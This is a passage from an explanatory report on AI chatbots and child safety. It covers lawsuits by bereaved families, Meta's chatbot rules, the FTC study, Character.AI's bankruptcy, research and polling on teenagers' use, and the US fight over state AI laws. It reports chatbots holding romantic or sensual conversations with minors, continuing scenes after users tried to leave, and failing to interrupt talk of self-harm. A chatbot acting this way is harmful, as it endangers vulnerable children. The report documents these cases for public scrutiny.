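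The cases are still open, and much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families must show that a defect in it caused an injury, but they need not show that OpenAI was careless. The San Francisco Focal reports in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, which would require the families to prove carelessness. Judges in the social media cases had already disagreed about whether apps are products. A California state judge held that the apps were not products but let negligence claims continue, while a federal judge examined the apps feature by feature.

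One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib told The San Francisco Focal that the family had never worried about ChatGPT, which Mathias first used for schoolwork and photo captions. Garcia had worried about the internet in general. She knew from social media that strangers could be dangerous and had taught Sewell to avoid predators online, but he was talking to chatbots on Character.AI, which she thought was a game.

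State governments have made the link to social media more directly. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents its product was safe when it was not. They also accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that many of these claims resemble those that states had settled with Meta two months earlier.

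### Meta's rules, the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission

Twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the passages were errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026, the company said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

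The rules tied chatbots to social media more closely than either lawsuit had, because they came from Meta, while the lawsuits concerned two newcomers, Character.AI and OpenAI. Four years before, Frances Haugen had made public internal Meta papers that recorded teenagers' complaints. The chatbot rules showed what Meta's own staff had been willing to permit, though not that any particular child had come to harm.

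Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had argued in 2023 for letting injured people sue AI companies, opened an investigation of Meta the next day. On 16 September he chaired a Senate hearing on harm from chatbots. The witnesses included Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who did not give her name. Garcia said she had never been allowed to read her son's last messages because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. She asked Congress to protect state liability laws, prohibit romantic or sensual chatbot conversations with children, require age checks, safety tests and plans for users in crisis, and give parents access to their children's data.

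Her written statement does not mention social media. The precedents she gave for action by Congress were tobacco, cars without seat belts and unsafe toys. Her anger at the industry did not depend on a comparison with social media, although her lawyers had brought their method from the social media cases.

On the day of the hearing, Altman announced that OpenAI was building a system to estimate users' ages and that ChatGPT would not flirt with users it classified as under 18. The senators could not rule on the families' cases, but several later proposed bills.

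Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' attention. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI. Character Technologies said it would work with the agency. The FTC did not accuse any of them of breaking the law, because it was using its power to study an industry, which may lead only to a report. The FTC began an earlier study of this kind, on social media and video streaming, in December 2020 and published the report in September 2024.

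### Character.AI closes its chats to minors and goes bankrupt

Character.AI's app was rated for ages 12 and over while Sewell used it, and the rating rose to 17 only after his death. In October 2025, while it faced lawsuits and questions from the FTC, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Teenagers kept their accounts and could use other features, but they lost access to the company's main product three years after its launch, when habits had formed.

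On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and moved to sell its assets. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, Harrison Dupré reports. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder". The judge let one bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, open the auction only if Character Technologies revealed the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

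Character Technologies announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of this, $24.7 million was in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

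The company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the service and that adults' chat histories will move with it, but accounts of users under 18 will not. This protects only children the company has identified as under 18. A 14-year-old who gave a false birth date and passed any later age checks would count as an adult.

### Haidt and Rausch on companion chatbots

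In the summer of 2025, Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch warned about companion chatbots in their introduction to Mandy McLean's *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, an essay on their website After Babel. Many of the companies that built social media are now building chatbots for children, they wrote, with the same promise to relieve loneliness, and "the track record of the industry so far is terrible". These companies earn more when people use a product for longer, which in their view leads to widespread addiction. They argued that children need time with friends in person, and that companions are still new enough to restrict, whereas social media is now so deeply embedded in children's lives that adults struggle to remove it.

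The record is good evidence about Meta and Snap, which offered teenagers social media and then chatbots. It is weaker evidence about the two companies that bereaved parents have brought to public attention, because neither ran a social network when Sewell and Adam used its chatbot. The argument about incentives applies better to these two companies. McLean, an AI developer and former teacher, explains that companion services usually offer a free version and charge for faster replies and longer memory. Sewell paid $9.99 a month. According to Character.AI, people who sent a first message went on to spend an average of over two hours on the platform.

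McLean also tested the service with an account registered to an 18-year-old. One of the first characters the service recommended continued a romantic scene after McLean tried to leave it. An account registered to a 13-year-old could still reach three of the four characters McLean had tried, including that one. This was one person's experience before the company closed its chats to minors, but it shows that the age controls were weak.

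Haidt and Rausch want to restrict AI companions even though they admit that nobody yet knows how these will shape children's emotional development. As with their argument for age limits on social media, the case is strong if children lose little by waiting, but researchers don't yet know whether that is true of lonely children.

### How many teenagers use chatbots as companions

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises parents and campaigns for stricter rules, found in 2025 that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and that over half did so regularly, meaning at least a few times a month. These figures don't show that most teenagers have an artificial friend, though people often cite them that way. A more telling result is that nearly a third found talking with an AI at least as satisfying as talking with a person.

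Common Sense Media's next survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), polled 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. About 86% had used AI and 67% had used a chatbot. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including the summaries in search results, so comparing it with the previous one can't show a trend.

| Among children who use AI | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Have used it for entertainment | 89% |
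| Have used it for schoolwork | 85% |
| Have practised conversations or social skills with it | 40% |
| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with it | 37% |
| Would find a month without it somewhat or very hard | 20% |

The 37% is about a third of all children in the survey. A quarter of those who had confided in AI, or about 8% of all the children, sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Among chatbot users, 17% had seen something they thought was wrong or unsuitable for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. Millions of American children have therefore talked to AI about their feelings, but a much smaller group seems to depend on it.

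### What studies have found

In the 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media leaves the cause open, since lonely children may turn to AI for support, or reliance on AI may displace healthier ways of coping. Research on social media has had the same trouble separating cause from effect. The organisation plans to repeat its survey with different children each year, which will show how use changes but not whether a particular child became lonely before or after starting to use a chatbot.

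In the best-known experiment, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks. The groups differed in whether ChatGPT answered in text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and in whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, depended on it more and saw less of other people. This finding, which McLean cites as early evidence of trouble, is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the kind of conversation but not the amount, and no group went without a chatbot. The effects of the random assignment were small and mixed. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent.

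In other experiments, by contrast, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and that the relief recurred each day for a week. A week is too short to rule out McLean's fear that someone could feel better each evening but have fewer friends after a year.

McLean also uses a survey of 1,006 users of Replika, another companion service, most of them students. Eight per cent said that Replika had displaced their relationships with people, as did 13% of those in crisis, while 3% said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Other researchers examined more than 30,000 conversations that users of Replika and Character.AI had shared, and found that the chatbots mirrored users' emotions and rarely interrupted when a conversation turned to abuse or self-harm. People tend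 to share their strangest conversations, so the sample doesn't show how often chatbots responded this way overall.

Nearly all of this research is about adults. McLean acknowledged in 2025 that nobody knew how the same products affect younger adolescents, and the 2026 survey can't show this either. It is plausible that companions make teenagers in general lonelier or more depressed, but there is less evidence for this than for the same claim about social media, where studies have at least followed teenagers over time.

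The deaths are evidence about whether chatbots are safe rather than about trends across a generation. The lawsuits provide a word-for-word record of what the chatbot said, which research on social media rarely had. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal 14-year-old, that is a serious fault regardless of what the average teenager experiences.

The transcripts are much weaker evidence that a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, some would die by suicide and leave long transcripts. A court can examine whether Adam Raine would have lived without ChatGPT, but neither his case nor 33 such cases can show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.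 The accounts of the students who credited Replika with saving their lives are anecdotes too, and any deaths that chatbots prevented would not appear in lawsuits.

### The warning from Oxford

In January 2025, a group at the Oxford Internet Institute warned of this difficulty in "From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence", published in the *Lancet Child and Adolescent Health* and summarised in a press release, *Oxford researchers outline recommendations for studying the impact of artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025). They said that research on AI could get caught up in a new media panic if it repeated the faults of research on social media.

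Mansfield and colleagues argued that researchers studying social media had often treated it as a single cause acting alone. These researchers had neglected the different ways young people use it and the circumstances that affect both their use and their mental health. Measures of use went out of date quickly, the most vulnerable young people were often missing from the data, and too few studies followed people over time or could identify causes. For AI, Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to ask questions that do not assume it is a problem, choose the exposures and outcomes that matter most, and use designs that can establish cause.

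Some of these faults have already returned. In the Common Sense survey, daily AI users can include both a child who reads search summaries and a child who confides in a chatbot every night, so the survey's link between AI use and loneliness is hard to interpret. The organisation's separate questions about feelings and personal problems are more useful. Asking how hard it would be to give up AI for a month assumes some danger of dependence, but the children could answer that it would be easy, and most did.

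The Oxford group includes Andrew Przybylski, Amy Orben's co-author on the 2019 analysis that Haidt and Rausch criticise. He and another author disclosed that they were contributing to a research collaboration with Meta, which had no say over their part in it. The group doesn't conclude that governments should leave companies alone, and Przybylski called for a framework to hold them accountable step by step, warning that otherwise "in ten years we could be back to square one". Cali and van Kolfschooten (2026), in *Beyond social media*, go further, arguing that chatbots should be governed as public health technologies.

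Research on chatbots could in principle be better than research on social media, because chatbot companies hold the full text of every conversation, with the time of each message, and researchers would not have to rely on teenagers' own estimates of their use. With consent and privacy safeguards, researchers could follow the same teenagers for a year and see whether they became lonely before or after they began confiding in a chatbot. But the companies decide who sees those records. Garcia learned only through a lawsuit that her son had written more in his last minutes than she had been able to read.

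## What parents think of AI, 2025–2026

Most American parents would accept their teenager using a chatbot to look something up, but few would accept their teenager using one for comfort. The best evidence is a Pew survey of 1,458 parents and their children aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports whether parents would be okay with each of eight uses. Pew also published what the teenagers said about how they had used chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026).

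| Use of a chatbot | Parents okay with it | Parents not okay with it | Teenagers who have done it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for information | 79% | 6% | 57% |
| Fun or entertainment | 69% | 11% | 47% |
| Making or editing images or videos | 66% | 14% | 38% |
| Summarising an article, book or video | 64% | 19% | 42% |
| Help with schoolwork | 58% | 23% | 54% |
| Getting news | 50% | 24% | 19% |
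| Casual conversation | 28% | 45% | 16% |
| Emotional support or advice | 18% | 58% | 12% |

Emotional support is the only use that most parents rejected, and between 11% and 23% were unsure about each item.

Parents of younger children make a similar distinction. In December 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,004 parents of children aged 8 and under about toys with built-in AI. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* reports that nearly half had bought one or considered it, and many hoped it would teach their child something. Most did not want the toy to act as a friend, though nearly one in five did. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) reports that 76% of parents were "less than comfortable" with mental health chatbots for children, despite a shortage of therapists. That phrase may include some parents who were neutral.

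The poorest parents in Pew's survey were the most open to their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, with three in ten accepting it, a higher share than among middle- and upper-income parents. But only about seven in ten parents with incomes under $75,000 would let their teenager search for information with a chatbot, compared with 83% of those with higher incomes. Black parents were also more comfortable with emotional support than Hispanic or White parents, and 65% of them accepted chatbots as a source of news, compared with about half of the other two groups. Pew didn't ask why. A family that can't afford a counsellor may have less to lose by trying a chatbot, but parents with incomes under $30,000 were also less likely to have talked with their teenager about chatbots, so some may have thought less about the risks.

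### What parents know about their children's use

In the Pew survey, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. The 28% of parents who weren't sure account for the gap. Only 18% said their teenager did not use chatbots, half the share of teenagers who did not, so few parents seem to have been confident but wrong.

Other surveys have found that parents of younger children also underestimate their children's use of AI. *New Fosi Research* (2026), from the American non-profit Family Online Safety Institute, reports on an Ipsos survey of about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia, conducted in March and April 2026. In that survey, 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 38% of children who said they had. In France, 40% of children aged 11 and 12 used general-purpose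 tools such as ChatGPT every week, but only 26% of their parents realised it (The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026)). British parents may be becoming more aware. The share who believed their children used AI for homework rose from 47% to 57% in ten months, according to Public First's *Parent Voice Project launches latest report* (2026), though some of that rise may be because more children were using it.

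Parents can overestimate teenagers' use of AI for companionship and personal advice, and underestimate their use of it to find information. In April 2026 YouGov surveyed 557 parents and 539 teenagers in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain for Common Sense Media. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of parents thought teenagers used AI for companionship, while 5% of teenagers said they did. The figures were 33% and 18% for personal advice, and 39% and 56% for finding information.

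Some of this difference may come from the method. The parents were describing children and teenagers in general, and their own child may be a bad guide to the rest. The teenagers, whom YouGov reached through their parents, may not have wanted to admit to having an AI friend. Even so, a fourfold difference is large. Della Volpe and colleagues suspect that parents have absorbed a story about AI replacing people. If so, many parents' idea of companion chatbots comes more from news of cases like Sewell Setzer's than from what they have seen at home.

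### AI in schools

Parents have given pollsters seemingly opposite answers about AI in schools. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American research group, had YouGov survey 2,000 parents of school-age children in July 2026. The institute's *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) reported that 75% favoured a "policy to pause the introduction of AI into schools" and 25% opposed it. Terry's *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (2026) reported from the same research that 56% wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely and another quarter wanted less of it.

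Yet 60% of school parents supported AI in classrooms in Morning Consult's monthly polls between March and May, five points more than the previous November (Beecher Local's *Survey*, 2026). In the same month as the "pause" poll, the school choice movement's awareness foundation surveyed 2,053 parents and published the results as *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters* (2026).

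In September 2026, the National Parents Union, an American network of parent groups that campaigns on education, surveyed 1,528 parents of public school students. In its report, *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), 71% supported banning students from using chatbots during the school day, and 77% wanted schools to teach students to use AI effectively. The two shares add up to 148%, so at least 48% of parents must have wanted both. These views are compatible, since a parent can want students to have a lesson about ChatGPT but not to use it in their other classes.

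The 60% support for AI in classrooms is harder to reconcile with the 56% support for blocking students' use completely. Some parents who supported AI in classrooms may have been thinking of teachers' use. Others probably have no settled view and agree with whichever proposal they hear. In another National Parents Union poll, in February 2026, 52% of parents saw about equal benefits and downsides in AI for schools, and the rest split almost evenly between optimists and pessimists.

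A smaller survey with a better sample supports this reading. In December 2025 Child Trends, an American research organisation, surveyed 720 parents and other carers of children aged 12 to 18 on a panel that recruits households at random. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 58% wanted schools to teach responsible AI use in all classes, 29% only in particular classes such as computer science, and 14% not at all. Of those surveyed, 34% thought AI would help their own child's education in the long run and 36% thought it would harm it. They named cheating as their top concern more often than privacy, misinformation or lost contact with teachers.

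Mothers in one survey were more wary. In October and November 2025, the research firm Count on Mothers, with researchers from the University of Chicago and University College London, surveyed 2,290 American mothers. About a third were open to AI in schools with proper oversight, a fifth wanted schools to limit children's exposure, and 6% called it a positive force (Klein (2026), in *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools*). Parents were particularly worried about privacy. In the 2025 PDK poll, an annual survey on education, nearly seven in ten parents opposed giving AI software access to students' grades and other personal information (Prothero (2025), in *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds*).

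### Children are more hopeful than their parents

Common Sense Media's surveys in America and Europe both found that parents were less likely than their children to think AI would benefit society. In the American survey, conducted in November 2025 before the European one, more than half of children aged 12 to 17 thought it would, while fewer than half of parents did (Common Sense Media, 2026). In the four European countries, 59% of teenagers and 40% of parents expected AI to help society in the long term. European teenagers and parents disagreed most about school, where 50% of teenagers but only 22% of parents thought AI would be good for learning.

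Parents and teenagers tend to disagree about using AI for school assignments. Klein (2026) reports in *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* that 52% of the American teenagers surveyed called it innovative and said schools should encourage it, while 34% called it unethical. Most parents thought it was unacceptable and should have consequences.

The teenagers also had many worries. Six in ten of the American teenagers, and seven in ten of their parents, expected that people would be unable to function without AI by the time today's teenagers are adults. About three in four of each group wanted government oversight. Pew asked the teenagers who expected AI to harm society for their main reason. The most common answers were overreliance and lost creativity (34%) and job losses (25%). Another 13% mentioned misinformation, which people also blame on social media. Only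 2% mentioned damage to relationships and 1% mentioned mental health, the two harms most discussed in the debate about companion chatbots.

More than half of the American parents also feared that AI would make it harder for their children to find work, and 36% of the European parents expected it to. But this fear can also make parents want more AI at school. In May 2026, 53% of American parents told the National Parents Union that AI skills would be very important or essential to their child's career. That share rose from 38% among the poorest parents to 68% among the richest.

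### Who should keep children safe

In the European survey, only 8% of parents were confident that AI companies put teenagers' safety first, and 60% were not confident at all. Among teenagers, 27% were confident. Only 2% of Danish parents had confidence in the companies, yet 47% expected AI to help society in the short term, the highest share in any country surveyed. Dutch parents were the most pessimistic, with 47% expecting it to do harm. YouGov interviewed only about 140 parents in each country, which gives a margin of error of about eight points, so small differences between countries mean little.

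Mothers and fathers disagree about what should replace trust in companies. In July 2026, Third Way, a centre-left American policy group, asked 1,000 registered voters whether parents should be mainly responsible for keeping their children safe online or whether the government should set basic safety standards. Sixty per cent of fathers chose parents, while mothers leaned towards the government by 48% to 44% (Whittaker, 2026, *Proceed with Caution*). Mothers were only part of the sample, so the government's four-point lead among them could be chance. The gap between mothers and fathers is large enough to take more seriously, though the question covered everything online and not AI in particular.

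Republican and Democratic parents hold largely similar views on AI. When the National Parents Union asked parents in February 2026 about four legal requirements for chatbots, Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning parents differed by only one point on each. The Institute for Family Studies found about three-to-one support for its pause among Republicans and similar support among Democrats, with independents slightly more supportive than Democrats. In Third Way's survey of voters, by contrast, 52% of Democrats wanted the government to set standards, compared with 37% of all voters. Parents in both parties seem to agree on what a chatbot should do for a child, but they may agree less when asked specifically about the government's role in ensuring it.

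### How wording and sponsorship affect the numbers

In February, 79% to 86% of parents supported each of the four requirements. Campaigners cite figures like these as proof of overwhelming demand for regulation, but the National Parents Union's *May 2026 Survey Topline* (2026) shows how much parents' answers depend on the question. The same 1,527 parents answered two consecutive questions about rules for AI.

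Thirty-eight per cent of respondents said federal policies on AI did too little to protect people under 18, 39% said the policies were about right, 9% said they went too far, and 14% were unsure.

The second question was whether the law should require chatbots to do each of five things. Ninety per cent supported requiring them to alert parents when a child asks about harmful or illegal behaviour. The least popular requirement, a parent's permission before a child can use the chatbot, had 81 per cent support.

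If 90% of parents wanted the alerts and 38% said that federal policies do too little, then at least 52% wanted the alerts but did not say that federal policies do too little. These views aren't necessarily contradictory. Some parents may have believed that the law already required such alerts, and others may have wanted their state to act instead of Washington. The wording of the questions also made it easy to answer them differently. The question about alerts describes a benefit to the parent, omits drawbacks such as less privacy for teenagers or frequent false alarms, and has no middle answer. The question about federal policies includes "about right", a comfortable choice for anyone who hasn't followed the subject. The 90% therefore measures how many parents like the idea of alerts when someone suggests it, while the 38% is closer to the share who were already dissatisfied with federal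 policies.

A forced choice between two statements can also exaggerate support for one when the other is unpopular. Della Volpe and colleagues asked European parents whether strong laws are needed to force companies to make AI safe, or whether governments should trust companies to innovate responsibly. Respondents chose laws by 77% to 14%. Third Way's question to American voters offered parents instead of companies as the alternative to government standards, and respondents chose parents by 52% to 37%. The two polls surveyed different populations, but government will nearly always look more popular when compared with technology companies than with parents.

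How pollsters find parents also affects the results. Pew and Child Trends used probability samples, which are drawn at random and can therefore include people who would never sign up for surveys. The National Parents Union's *February 2026 Survey Topline* (2026) says that its pollster, Echelon Insights, used an online exchange of people available for surveys, then weighted the results to match the population by age, race, education and other traits. Weighting can't correct for differences nobody measured. Parents who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other parents, and those who rush may agree with every statement, which would inflate support for almost any rule. Echelon removed the fastest and least attentive respondents but probably missed some.

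On one point where the surveys can be compared, the wording of the question mattered far more than the sample. In the May survey, which polled volunteers, 12% of parents said schools should not focus at all on teaching students to use AI effectively. Child Trends, which used a random sample, found that 14% did not want schools to teach responsible use at all. A question about blocking students' use, by contrast, produced a figure of 56%.

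Poll sponsors choose how to describe the answers as well as which questions to ask. The National Parents Union described that 12% as one parent in eight who thinks schools should "stay away from AI altogether", which is not what the parents had said. On the same web page, it reported that 71% wanted chatbots banned during the school day, but argued that parents don't want bans. In March 2026 it had used its February poll to oppose a child safety bill in Congress, saying in *NPU Poll* (2026) that parents were asking for full preservation of stronger state laws. The February questionnaire has no question about the bill or state laws.

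Other sponsors have interests too. The Institute for Family Studies campaigns for stricter rules on technology. Its question about a "pause" sounds mild and temporary, and the answers add up to 100%, so undecided parents don't appear in the result. Disney and TikTok paid for the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, and the institute's members include Google, Snap and TikTok. Its press release calls family conversation the strongest online safety tool, a conclusion that would require little from the companies. But it also reports a result unfavorable to them, that only 27% of parents think technology companies protect children effectively. A more obvious weakness of the survey is that Ipsos did not weight the answers to match the population.

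### What connects these views to social media

None of these surveys included a question for parents about whether AI is repeating the harms of social media. The comparison usually comes from the people who publish the results. Common Sense Media wrote of its 2026 survey of children that the conversation was lagging behind the technology "just like we saw with smartphones and social media" (SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026)). The National Parents Union went further in its memo *Parents Want Guardrails in the Age of AI*, treating parents' opinions of social media as if they were opinions of AI chatbots. Of the memo's seven polling figures, six are about social media or online platforms, one is about students' data, and none is about chatbots.

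Its own May survey gives a reason not to do that. Parents rated the effect that each of five technologies was "currently having on your child":

| Technology | Mostly positive | Equally positive and negative | Mostly negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The internet in general | 26% | 52% | 16% |
| Texting with other children | 23% | 44% | 17% |
| AI | 22% | 42% | 18% |
| Mobile phones in general | 19% | 48% | 22% |
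| Social media | 13% | 39% | 37% |

Twice as many parents saw mostly harm from social media as from AI. If parents had simply transferred their opinion of social media to AI, the two rows would be much more similar. The National Parents Union's slides, *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026), conclude that parents "don't fear AI the way they fear social media". But the question was about effects so far, and many of the children were in primary school, so parents who saw no harm yet may still have expected it. Harris and Raskin made much the same point about social media in 2023.

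Answers to the question about federal policies give their side some support. While 44% of parents said the government did too little to protect children on social media, almost as many, 38%, said so of AI. Excluding parents who were unsure, the figures are 48% and 44%. Parents saw half as much harm from AI as from social media but wanted almost as much extra protection, as one would expect if their experience with social media had convinced them that governments should act early. Yet 35% also said the government did too little to protect children on the internet in general, which parents had rated best of the five technologies. Many parents may just want more protection for children anywhere online.

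In the European survey, 85% of parents supported holding "AI and social media companies" accountable for serious harm. The question combined the two kinds of company, so it is unclear which one the parents had in mind.

Parents' own comments are also inconclusive. A mother in New York told Count on Mothers that much more research was needed before the industry could use "our children as guinea pigs". The same complaint could be made about Instagram, but she also objected to products that companies call educational tools. A mother in Kentucky worried that children couldn't tell a person from a bot, which is a newer problem. Neither mother mentioned social media in the remarks Klein quotes.

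A closer parallel between social media and generative AI is that parents do not know about all of their children's use of either. In the Family Online Safety Institute's survey, 46% of parents and 54% of children said the child had scrolled through social media in the past week. The parents' figure was 85% of the children's, compared with 71% for generative AI, so parents were missing a larger share of their children's AI use. This similarity could make the comparison persuasive to a parent who once discovered a child's Instagram account by accident, but it is little evidence of what parents think of AI.

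In YouGov polls in spring 2026, parents of children under 18 were more likely than other adults to say that parents should let their children use AI tools. These parents are younger on average, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that hostility to AI comes mainly from parents' experience of raising children in the age of social media, since that experience should have made them stricter than other adults.

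The connection between fears about social media and opposition to AI is clearest in schools, where both are part of a broader concern about screens. New York City's public schools banned AI up to eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, and Los Angeles prohibited it in every grade after blocking phones during the school day and limiting time on laptops. Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* attributes resistance to classroom technology to research on heavy screen use, a feeling that schools bought software faster than the evidence justified, and more recent alarm about AI. Parents who had fought to remove phones from classrooms could want ChatGPT removed too, even if they didn't see it as another Instagram.

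## Child safety in the American fight over AI law, 2025–2026

School districts could ban ChatGPT from their classrooms on their own, but rules for the companies that make chatbots have to come from state legislatures or Congress. Since 2025, American politicians have fought over which should write them. The fight is about preemption, in which a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules.

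Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails where it conflicts with state law, and Congress can choose how much room to leave the states. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since states may make employers pay more. Congress can also set a ceiling, which forbids states to go further than the federal rule. Section 230 includes a ceiling, because it bars lawsuits against online services under state laws that are inconsistent with it. AI companies want a ceiling because they could otherwise face 50 sets of rules. Their opponents fear that Congress would cancel the states' rules and never replace them with good ones.

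### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a short provision to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with a few exceptions, such as laws that made AI easier to deploy. The provision set no federal standard to replace the state laws.

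The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote is a poor guide to what members thought of the ban on state AI laws, because rejecting the ban would have meant voting against the president's whole programme. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

Forty state attorneys general had already objected to the ban, and Common Sense Media led a coalition of 77 organisations against it. In *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, argued for removing the ban because it had nothing to do with the budget, it infringed on states' rights while leaving families without any federal protection, and the public hated it.

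Steyer's first reason mattered in the Senate. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority but only if its provisions affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money. States could keep enforcing their AI laws if they gave up a share of that money. Seventeen Republican governors still asked for the provision to be removed. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and could lose only three of their own votes and still pass the bill, so each Republican who objected had a lot of influence.

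One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the lead Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill to make social media companies protect minors. Her state, the home of country music, had a new law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses.

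But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. If a state required chatbot companies to check their users' ages, for example, a company could have argued in court that the checks were too burdensome for the law to qualify, even though it was plainly a child-safety law. Opponents said this condition removed most of the protection the exemption gave such laws.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. She said it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass KOSA and a privacy law before it stopped states from acting. She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed deleting the ban, and early on 1 July 2025 the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted to delete it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

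### How much child safety mattered

Opposition to the ban was less solid than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban's supporters had nothing to gain by voting with the losing side. Senators also voted against the ban for different reasons, including concern for states' rights, teenagers and country singers.

The statements are more informative. Blackburn, who ended the compromise, put children first in her list of people at risk and made a child-safety law one of her conditions for accepting preemption later. Cruz's exemptions suggest he thought concerns about children and artists were keeping him from a majority. The governors and attorneys general, however, were defending their own powers, and would have had reason to object even if the child-safety exemption had no loopholes. Even Steyer, who runs a children's organisation, began with budget procedure and states'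 rights.

Child safety was probably most useful to Republicans who generally dislike regulation, because it gave them a reason to defy their party's leaders without seeming hostile to business. It was one of several objections that together succeeded, and nobody can say whether it would have done so alone.

### The executive order of December 2025

In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December. On 11 December, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules were hardest on start-ups, that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reached beyond the state's borders. He cited a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" as an example of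 forced bias.

Trump relied on lawsuits, funding and federal agencies to fight state AI laws because a president can't repeal them by decree. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge these laws in court. He gave the commerce secretary 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of their remaining broadband funding. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

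The order's exemption for child-safety laws appears only in section 8, where Trump asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress. They were not to propose "preempting otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own purchases of AI. The sections on lawsuits and funding have no such exemption. One ground for listing a state law was that it might compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and some laws written to protect children require companies to report to the state.

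An administration that had promised to protect children would have hurt itself politically by suing over a chatbot law, so these laws were probably less likely to be challenged than the wording suggests. By December, the White House's starting position included the exemption for child safety that Cruz had offered in June as a late concession.

### What the chatbot laws require

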